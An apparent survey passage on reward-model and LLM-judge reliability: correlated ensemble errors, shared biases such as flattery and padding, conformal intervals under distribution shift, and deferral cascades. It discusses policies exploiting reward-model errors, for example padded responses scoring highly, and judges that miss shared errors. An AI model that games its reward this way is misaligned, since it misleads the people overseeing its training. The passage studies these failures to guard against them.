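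$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}.$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Both $q$ and $c$ appear in every score, so they cancel. If the offsets are equal as well, what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

For $J = 5$ models with error variance $\sigma^2 = 1$ and pairwise error correlation $\rho = 0.6$, the variance of the average's error is $0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68$, and the expected disagreement is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would give an equally good average. Here it is $J/(1+(J-1)\rho) = 5/3.4 \approx 1.47$, and even with infinitely many such models it would be only about 1.67.

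| Correlation | Error variance of the average | Effective number | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.47 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 |

The ensemble in the bottom row has the lowest disagreement and the worst average, so a developer who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would trust it most. Disagreement can still help find responses on which individual errors are large, but averaging already reduces those errors.

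### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

One might hope that a cleverer statistic could recover $c$ from the scores. The preprint proves that none can, and the proof takes one line. Choose any function $h$ of the prompt and response that averages zero over the policy's responses. Add it to quality and subtract it from every model's error:

$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j.$$

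An ensemble's scores alone can't separate a response's quality from an error that all the models share. Suppose all five models give about 2 to a summary that says two drugs work equally well. Its quality may be 2 with no shared error, or −1 with a shared error of 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so the mean, the minimum, the disagreement and anything else computed from them are the same too. Adding more models doesn't help, however different they are. Telling the two cases apart requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

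### How much a search can exploit

Shared error matters more once something selects for it. Let $K$ be the number of sampled responses (the N in best-of-N), and $z_k$ the error of the ensemble's average on response $k$. The preprint assumes that the tails of $z_k$ are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$ for every $\lambda$. Then for any $\lambda > 0$,

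$$\mathbb{E}\max_k z_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_k} \;\le\; \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the $K$, so this bound also limits how far its score overstates its quality, apart from the prompt's offset. The expected loss in quality compared with the best response sampled is at most twice this bound.

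For 32 samples, the bound is 2.63 with one model of unit variance and 2.17 with the five correlated models. With five independent models, it would be 1.18. The bound grows slowly with the number of samples. Going from 32 samples to 1,024 doubles $\log K$ and raises the bound for the correlated models from 2.17 to 3.07.

This is reassuring only if the assumption about the tails holds. A rare response that every model overrates by 10 would break it, and a variance estimated from ordinary responses would not reveal the problem. The bound can also cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, if the same condition holds at each step. That condition may fail in reinforcement learning, because the policy moves towards the errors, and the preprint does not claim to cover that case.

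### Two anchors

Estimating $v$ requires an anchor, which is an outside measurement of quality. Suppose the anchor is a stronger judge's score, $\tilde q = q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the judge's error. Subtracting $\tilde q$ from the ensemble's average and removing the prompt's offset leaves $z - \eta$. If $\eta$ is independent of $z$, this has variance $\mathrm{Var}(z) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta)$. If $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is 0.68 and $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ is 0.5, the ensemble would appear to have an error variance of 1.18. The extra 0.5 looks exactly like shared error, because the same noise enters every model's measured error.

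The preprint's remedy is to use two anchors and take the covariance of the two measured errors:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z - \eta_1,\, z - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(z) - \mathrm{Cov}(z,\eta_2) - \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,z) + \mathrm{Cov}(\eta_1,\eta_2).$$

This equals $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ if each anchor's error is uncorrelated with the ensemble's error and with the other anchor's. In a simulation built to meet these conditions, the true variance was 0.625. The two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.004 of that value, while estimates from a single noisy anchor were as high as 1.63.

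These conditions are hard to meet. If both anchors make the ensemble's shared error, so that $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = c$, the formula gives $0.68 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.08$ and the audit wrongly rates the ensemble as excellent. Two more reward models trained on similar comparisons would therefore be poor anchors. The preprint recommends anchors that use different mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge, which limits the remedy to tasks where answers can be checked. On open-ended prompts, its two held-out reward models ranked responses in somewhat opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.21.

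Its experiments with real reward models are small. On school maths problems, the average score from five models in three families selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did. No other rule for combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. A guarantee computed from 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful, and a tight one would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

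### Judges from different companies

Combining models from different companies should help if shared pretraining causes shared errors, but some shared errors may remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. In the same study, language models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

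Other researchers have estimated the effective number of judges in a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a panel that labels shopping data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested panels on RewardBench pairs.

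| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved. The panel was no more accurate than its best member, although the panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than each of its judges.

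Changing the training seed helped little here too. Two Qwen judges that differed only in seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by 0.11.

However, wrong labels in the benchmark may have inflated the correlation of 0.56 between the three frontier judges' errors. The judges agreed with the labels on about 92% of pairs, so even a few wrong labels would account for much of their measured error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three judges that err independently on 6% of pairs would show a correlation of 0.29, which is still well below 0.56. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels only on the small open models, which err so often that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

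Adding the weaker models to the three frontier judges gave the highest effective number of independent votes. But the larger panel's majority was right on only 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the frontier judges alone, since independent votes help little if they are often wrong.

These panels all consist of language-model judges, which need not have been trained on the same comparisons. Reward models often share both a base model and preference data, so I would not expect them to be more independent than these judges. The kind of model may not matter much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, but could not determine which of several possible causes was responsible.

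Some developers discard responses on which the judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studies such a filter in reinforcement learning and warns that it may remove cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem. The filter also keeps cases where every judge missed the problem, because the judges agree on them.

### Biases in strong reward models

Researchers have identified some of the shared errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested features such as padding, vagueness and agreeing too much with the user. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and at −0.12 with people's choices. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. People could judge these cases, so the errors don't simply come from raters' mistakes, which are a separate problem.

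*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) examines five reward models, including the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2, and finds biases involving length, expressions of doubt, flattery, the order of answers and the writing style of particular language models. For some of these biases, the paper identifies a single direction $p$ in the model's activations and removes it by replacing the activation vector $a$ with $a - (p^\top a)\,p$. This reduced the biases involving length, doubt and order without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2, but it did not work well for flattery or writing style. The method also needs examples of a bias, so it can only be used on biases that someone has already noticed.

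An older DeBERTa reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. Averaging the scores of old and new models would cancel part of this length bias, and their disagreement would reveal it. But all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", so an ensemble of them would too, with no disagreement about which answer is better.

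## What can conformal prediction guarantee when the inputs shift?

An ensemble's disagreement and a Bayesian head's uncertainty both come from the reward model itself, and neither necessarily matches the size of its actual errors. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses measured errors instead. Developers collect human ratings of responses that the reward model did not train on, measure how far its scores are from those ratings, and use the differences to set an interval around each new score. The guarantee on that interval holds however inaccurate the reward model is, but it assumes that the new cases are like the rated ones.

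### Ninety-nine errors and an interval

Suppose a judge scores summaries from 1 to 5 and people have rated 99 of them. For summary $i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the judge's score, $y_i$ the human rating and $V_i = |y_i - \hat y_i|$ the calibration error. Split conformal prediction sorts the errors and builds the interval

$$C = [\hat y - q,\ \hat y + q], \qquad q = V_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

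where $V_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest error and $1-\alpha$ is the target coverage, meaning how often the interval should contain the human rating. For 90% coverage and $n = 99$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 and the judge gives a new summary 3.6, the interval runs from 2.8 to 4.4.

The proof is short. Add the new summary's unknown error, $V_{100}$, to the other 99, and assume that the 100 errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Then $V_{100}$ has the same chance of being the smallest, the largest or anything in between. Without ties, it is at most $q$ exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, so

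$$P(y_{100} \in C) = P(V_{100} \le V_{(90)}) = \frac{90}{100}.$$

With fewer than nine rated summaries, $k$ exceeds $n$, so no measured error is large enough for a 90% guarantee, and the method sets $q$ to infinity.

A judge that scored at random would also get 90% coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to be useful. In this basic version, every response gets the same $\pm 0.8$, whether it is an ordinary paragraph or a page of formulas, so the interval shows how large the judge's errors usually are but can't be used to detect anything about a particular response.

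### Average coverage and coverage for each case

The 90% guarantee is an average over new cases and possible calibration sets. Suppose 10% of summaries are unusual, and the intervals contain the rating for 95% of ordinary summaries but only 45% of unusual ones. Average coverage is then $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 90\%$. If a new policy writes unusual summaries half the time, coverage falls to 70%, even though the judge and the raters have not changed.

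A 90% guarantee for each individual case would be much better, but without assumptions about the data it requires intervals too wide to be informative. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) therefore aim for the right coverage within each of several chosen groups, such as medical topics. They remove doubtful claims from a language model's answer so that the remaining claims are probably all true. When the guarantee held only on average, filtered answers were much less likely to be correct on subjects that the model's training text probably covered thinly.

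Stronger guarantees also remove more of the answer. With a fixed 90% guarantee, an earlier version of the filter deleted nearly all of an answer about the shingles vaccine, while Cherian and colleagues kept almost all of it by lowering the guarantee to 63%. On medical questions, filtering at 90% kept 24% of claims on average, or 39% after they improved the score that ranks the claims. Their adaptive version varies the guarantee from answer to answer, and the stated probabilities, between 50% and 85%, matched the actual rates well. But developers have to choose the groups beforehand and have labels for them, so a kind of response that nobody foresaw gets no guarantee of its own.

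### Intervals for a judge's ratings

*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests nine conformal methods on language models that rate text. These methods use the judge's output logits for the possible ratings, so the width of the interval can vary from one text to another. The interval can be wider when the judge assigns about equal probability to ratings of 2 and 4 than when it assigns nearly all its probability to 3.

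The data included 1,600 summaries, each rated by three people on four qualities, and four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each. Sheng and colleagues randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 30 times. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini with two of the methods. One of these, quantile regression, estimates the two ends of the interval and then adjusts them using the calibration errors. The other estimates a histogram of likely ratings.

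| Material | Quantile regression, width | Coverage | Histogram method, width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, consistency | 1.15 | 94.2% | 0.67 | 89.0% |
| Summaries, coherence | 2.87 | 93.2% | 2.41 | 83.0% |
| Reasoning, DROP | 3.82 | 96.7% | 1.86 | 68.9% |
| Reasoning, GSM8K | 3.53 | 95.7% | 1.98 | 78.7% |

A scale from 1 to 5 is 4 points wide, so an interval 3.82 points wide covers almost all of it. The judge's ratings of consistency help predict the rating a person would give, but its ratings of reasoning are of little help.

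Random halves of the same dataset are exchangeable, so coverage of 69% against a target of 90% means the method as run must have broken some other condition of the theorem. One possibility is that the same cases were used both to fit and to calibrate the intervals, which would make the calibration errors too small. A developer should check coverage on fresh labels even when a method comes with a proof.

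Sheng and colleagues also round the ends of the intervals. If ratings are whole numbers, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3, and widening it to run from 2 to 4 can only raise coverage. They found that the midpoint of the interval was closer to the human ratings than the judge's original score. These results don't show how the method performs under a shift, because splitting the data at random makes the two halves alike.

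### Weighting the calibration cases

Old errors remain useful under covariate shift, because people would still rate any given response as before. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by how much more common such an input is in the new data than in the old:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}.$$

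Here $x$ is the new case, and $p_i$ is the share for calibration error $V_i$. The new case has the remaining share, $w(x)/(\sum_j w(x_j) + w(x))$, which the method places at infinity because the new error is unknown and could be any size. The method then adds up the shares from the smallest error upward, and $q$ is the error at which the total first reaches 90%. If every weight is 1, each of the 100 shares is 1% and $q$ is again the 90th smallest error.

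Now keep the 99 calibration weights at 1 and raise only the weight of the new case.

| Weight of the new case | Share at infinity | $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest error |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest error |
| 11 | 10.0% | 99th smallest (the largest) |
| 12 | 10.8% | Infinite |

The measured errors have a combined share of $99/(99+w)$, which is at least 90% only if $w \le 11$. If $w$ is larger, the interval includes every possible rating.

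An infinite interval is appropriate here because 99 calibration errors are too little evidence about responses with a weight of 12, which are twelve times as common now as in the data the calibration cases came from. Any finite interval would depend on a guess about errors that nobody measured.

However, the refusal depends only on the weights. The interval would still be infinite if all 99 calibration errors were zero, so this part of the method detects unfamiliar inputs, whether or not their scores are wrong. Infinite intervals also count as correct, because they always contain the rating. If half of all intervals are infinite, the finite ones could contain the rating only 80% of the time without breaking the 90% guarantee.

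Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They simulated a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals averaged 82.2% coverage on the shifted cases, and intervals with the true weights averaged 90.8%. They also estimated the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives a probability $p$ that an input is new, the weight is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. Coverage with these estimates was 91.0%.

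Those inputs had five numerical features, and estimating the ratio for text is much harder. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the ratio must be known exactly or approximated well. A classifier that perfectly separated old responses from new ones would give weights of zero and infinity. Even in the wing data, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which Tibshirani and colleagues had to cap at 0.99.

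Uneven weights also reduce the amount of useful data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If 90 of the 99 calibration cases have a weight of 0.1 and nine have a weight of 10, the effective sample size $\hat n$ is only about 11. Coverage still averages at least 90%, but it varies much more from one calibration set to another than it would with equal weights.

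### When training moves the policy

For a shift that comes from policy training, nobody has to estimate the weight. If the reference policy wrote the calibration responses and the prompts stay the same, the weight is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \exp \sum_{t} \big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big],$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. Both language models can compute these probabilities. The trouble is the sum. Suppose the log-probability of each token rises by just 0.05 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which makes each token about 5% more likely. Over 200 tokens the sum is 10, and the weight is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$.

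The limit in the example was 11. If the calibration weights average 1, a finite 90% interval for such a response would take about 198,000 human ratings. In practice the problem would be worse, because most of the reference policy's responses would have weights far below 1 and the average would depend on a few rare ones.

Best-of-N shifts the response distribution much less. The weight of the selected response is $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the reference policy's responses to that prompt with a lower score, so the weight is at most $N$. By the same calculation, roughly 144 ratings would be enough for best-of-16 and 4,600 for best-of-512. Weighted conformal prediction is therefore realistic for selecting among samples, but hardly for long responses from a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

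The alternative is to restrain the policy until the weights are manageable. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, cap the ratio at some value $b$:

$$\pi_b(y \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi(y \mid x),\ b\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

A very small $b$ gives the reference policy, which must already be safe enough, and a very large $b$ gives the fully trained policy. The procedure raises $b$ step by step and stops before the weighted rate of bad outcomes in the calibration data, plus an allowance for the new case, exceeds the user's limit.

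*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that standard weighted conformal prediction assumes the new distribution doesn't depend on the calibration data. Using that data to choose the policy violates this assumption. Prinster and colleagues prove a guarantee that accounts for the choice of $b$, with an extra term for how much $b$ would change if one calibration case were replaced.

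They tested this on a language model with 14 million parameters, which wrote 32-token sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the constraints. The cap controlled that rate, and when the limit on it was set above 60%, the search found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. But at 0.05 nats per token, 32 tokens give a ratio of only 5. The experiment does not show how much a policy could improve under such a cap when its responses are hundreds of tokens long. The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, and it assumes that the distribution of prompts does not shift.

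### Certifying the verdicts that get through

Developers often want a guarantee about the verdicts a judge returns, such as that at most 10% are wrong. A judge could meet that limit by answering almost nothing, so *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also requires it to answer a minimum share of cases. The procedure tests a fixed list of confidence thresholds and either certifies one that meets both requirements or refuses to certify any.

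The procedure uses labelled cases from the old distribution to estimate errors, and unlabelled cases from the new one to estimate how many would get an answer. It needs more labels as the requirements on errors and on the number of cases answered get closer to the limit of what is achievable. In simulations, the number of labels grew almost exactly with the inverse square of the distance to that limit, so halving the distance took about four times as many labels.

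Liu, Qiao and colleagues then ran the procedure in 1,024 simulated settings. It certified a threshold in 583 of them with the true weights, but in only 8 with weights estimated from data. None of the certified thresholds broke either limit, though the eight from estimated weights are little evidence by themselves. Among methods without the joint guarantee, weighted conformal prediction broke the limits in 40 settings, by a statistical test that allows for the number of settings, and simply trusting the estimated rates did so in 662.

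They also tested a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news stories (NewsQA). The procedure returned no threshold. This was probably correct, since a later analysis estimated that no threshold could have met the error limit while answering enough of the questions. Some systems instead escalate such cases to a stronger judge and guarantee a rate of agreement with people.

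The number of certificates drops from 583 to 8 because the weights are unknown. Developers therefore have a problem with both kinds of shift. The weights for new prompts may be moderate, but nobody knows them. Anyone with both models can compute the weights for a newly trained policy, but they are usually far too large.

### UARM: calibrate once, then train

Some researchers use conformal intervals inside policy training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Each response then gets an advantage,

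$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate the danger with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A padded, repetitive response scores 20, a good one scores 8, and the mean is 9. The advantages are +1.66 for the padding and −0.15 for the good tip.

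Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to output several quantiles of the rating instead of one score. The median becomes the reward. The interval is the narrowest run of neighbouring quantiles that spans a fixed number of steps, and conformal calibration on 20% of the training data chooses this number for 90% coverage. Dividing the interval's width by 1.645 and squaring gives a noise variance $\nu_i^2$ for each response. (A Gaussian's 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so this doubles the standard deviation that the width implies.) The new advantage is

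$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \nu_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s}, \qquad \sigma_s^2 = \sigma^2 - \overline{\nu^2},$$

where $\overline{\nu^2}$ is the group's average noise variance.

In the example, $\sigma^2$ is about 43.9. If the noise variance is 100 for the padded response and 1 for each of the others, the padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40. But the good tip's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still subtracts the plain mean, which the padding has inflated. The improvement also depends on the padded response having a wide interval, since its advantage would still be 1.64 if its noise variance were 1 as well.

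Pan and colleagues compared UARM with other methods on three datasets. Each method selected the half of the test responses on which it was most confident, and the table gives its mean squared error on that half.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

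UARM's narrow intervals seem to go with small errors, but each method also makes its own predictions, so part of the advantage may come from better scores rather than better uncertainty estimates. The table reports error, not coverage, and the test responses come from the same datasets as the calibration responses.

These results don't show that the calibration holds as the policy changes, and there are good reasons to expect that it doesn't. The coverage theorem requires the policy's responses to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Those cases are responses in a fixed dataset, so the condition probably fails at the first training step, and it fails more badly as the policy moves towards high scores. The calibration also fixes a single number of quantile steps for all responses, but the network has to extrapolate the width of those steps for an unfamiliar response, as do the variance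 heads that Lou and colleagues trained.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may harm reliability and suggest recalibrating during training. They claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their main experiments are all offline, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

Recalibration is practical when a program can supply the labels. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a policy should write for each problem in training. Sampling stops once the threshold leaves only one plausible answer, which reduced the number of answers by 49% to 70% at the same accuracy. *C-GRPO* recomputes the thresholds at regular intervals from the current policy's new answers to held-out problems. Each recalibration requires only computation, because a program can check the answers. UARM would need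 people to rate new responses every time, and the guarantee would weaken again as soon as training resumed.

### A guarantee about ratings

Even with perfect recalibration, the guarantee applies only to the kind of label used for calibration. In the proof, $y_i$ was the human rating of the summary, not its true quality, so 90% coverage means that the prediction set contains the human rating 90% of the time. UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, so on that dataset UARM's guarantee is about that model's ratings.

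Conformal prediction cannot detect errors in the labels themselves. For example, the raters would give a 5 to the summary that turns "no significant difference" into "equally good", but a statistician would give it a 2. The judge gives it 4.8, and the interval of ±0.8 contains the raters' score. Such summaries are common in the calibration data, so the weight is close to 1 and the method does not refuse.

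The summary full of formulas would probably have a large weight and get an infinite interval, which is the right result. If the developers then asked the same raters to score a few hundred similar summaries, the weight would fall and the interval would become finite. It would contain the raters' score 90% of the time, but that score may not reflect the summary's quality because the raters could not follow the formulas.

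## When should a reward model abstain or hand a case to a human?

A wide interval or low confidence shows that a score is doubtful, but not whether anyone else would judge the case better. A developer can let the reward model abstain, giving no verdict, or defer the case to a person or a stronger judge. Deferral makes sense only if the new verdict is better by enough to justify its cost.

Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the judge is right on case $x$, $h(x)$ the probability that the human is right, and $c$ the cost of asking, measured in wrong verdicts. Deferral pays if

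$$h(x) - m(x) > c.$$

Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of responses and a detector flags 200 of them. The judge is right on 95% of the other 800 and on 70% of the flagged ones.

| Who decides the 200 flagged cases | Correct among the 200 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, 70% accurate | 140 | 90% |
| People who are 85% accurate on them | 170 | 93% |
| People who are 55% accurate on them | 110 | 87% |

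At 85% reviewer accuracy, the 200 reviews add 30 correct verdicts. If a review costs $2, each extra correct verdict costs about $13, so deferral is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more than $13 of damage. At 55% accuracy, the reviews cost the same and make the results worse. The detector flags the same cases either way, so a developer can't use its AUROC to determine whether review will help.

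Preference benchmarks usually treat the human choice as the correct answer, which makes the bad outcome easy to miss. By that standard, $h(x)$ is 100% and every deferral looks like an improvement. Measuring the 85% or the 55% requires answers from another source, such as an expert or a program.

### Risk-coverage curves and what a threshold leaves out

The usual approach is to accept a verdict only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage here means the share of verdicts that are accepted, not how often an interval contains the human rating. Risk is the error rate among the accepted verdicts. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, ranked from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and ninth are wrong. Accepting the top four gives 40% coverage and 0% risk, accepting the top five gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, and accepting all ten gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. A risk-coverage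 curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how many verdicts two judges could give under different risk limits on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers.

| Limit on risk | Coverage, Qwen 7B | Coverage, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
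| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

These results can be used to estimate the judge's accuracy on the rejected cases, which helps decide what to do with them. Llama agreed with people on 76.7% of all pairs. At the 10% limit, it agreed on about 90% of the 54.3% that it kept, so it would have agreed on only about 61% of the rest. A reviewer who is more accurate than that on the rejected pairs would improve on the judge, before counting the cost of review.

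A confidence threshold uses only $m(x)$. It picks the right cases to defer if people are equally accurate on all of them, but cases that are hard for the judge are often hard for people too. A learned deferral rule also estimates $h(x)$. Developers train it on cases for which they have the judge's verdict, a person's verdict and a correct answer from another source. The rule defers when the estimated gain from human review exceeds its cost.

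Suppose the judge is 70% likely to be right on each of two health summaries from earlier. The raters are 95% accurate on the one in question-and-answer form and 55% accurate on the one full of formulas. A threshold of 75% sends both to the raters. A deferral rule that sends a case only when the raters are more than 5 points more accurate than the judge sends just the first, and with data on statisticians it could send the second to a statistician. The summary that turns "no significant difference" into "equally good" is harder to catch. The judge's confidence is high, so no sensible threshold would flag it, and a learned rule would need examples that a statistician had already corrected.

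### A cascade from cheap judges to strong ones

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to set confidence thresholds so that accepted verdicts agree with the human majority at a chosen rate. They first needed a better confidence score, because GPT-4's estimates of how often people would agree with it were much too high.

Their score comes from simulated annotators. Where the data include individual choices, each of five prompts contains five examples of one person's preferences and asks the judge to predict that person's choice on the new pair. Where the data have only one label per pair, each prompt uses a different set of examples instead. The confidence is the highest average probability:

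$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} p(y \mid x,\ \text{examples}_j).$$

If the five probabilities for the first response are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the confidence is their average, 0.7. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chat assistants, this method lowered GPT-4's ECE from 21.7% to 9.5%. Its AUROC for separating correct from wrong verdicts rose from 64.2% to 72.3%. When Jung and colleagues put random labels on the examples, the ECE still fell to 11.3% and the AUROC rose to 70.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating particular people.

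The next step is to set the threshold, using up to 500 pairs with human labels. Starting from a very high threshold, the procedure lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the accepted verdicts $n$ and the disagreements with people $k$, and computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement:

$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

The procedure stops before this bound exceeds the chosen limit $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, a threshold passes with no disagreements among 22 verdicts, or with five among 91. In the second case the measured disagreement rate is 5.5%, and the remaining 4.5 percentage points allow for sampling error. The limit then holds for at least 90% of the calibration sets a developer might draw.

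The cascade starts with Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no verdict. The procedure calibrates each later judge only on the pairs that the earlier judges left undecided, and divides $\delta$ equally among the three.

| Dataset | Target agreement | Coverage | Random splits that met the target | Accepted verdicts from GPT-4 |
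|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. Accepting every judgment for which GPT-4's unadjusted confidence was above 85% met the target in only 0.1% of splits. The cascade costs 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair when it uses five simulated annotators, but about two thirds as much when it uses one. Going from five to one reduces coverage only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

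Jung and colleagues also tested distribution shift by calibrating on answers from one group of language models and judging answers from another. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of splits, although coverage fell to 55.4%. This is encouraging for developers who reuse old labels to judge new models. However, all the prompts came from the same dataset, and they didn't train any model to score well with the judge.

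Each of 600 pairs received three to five new labels to show which cases the cascade leaves undecided. On average, 81.5% of raters sided with the majority on the undecided pairs, compared with 90.2% on the others. The 81.5% is weaker agreement than it seems, because raters choosing at random would side with their own majority 75% of the time on average in groups of three, and 69% in groups of four or five. People therefore disagree on many of the undecided pairs, and a label from one more rater would be noisy.

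### Both orders, and a looser guarantee

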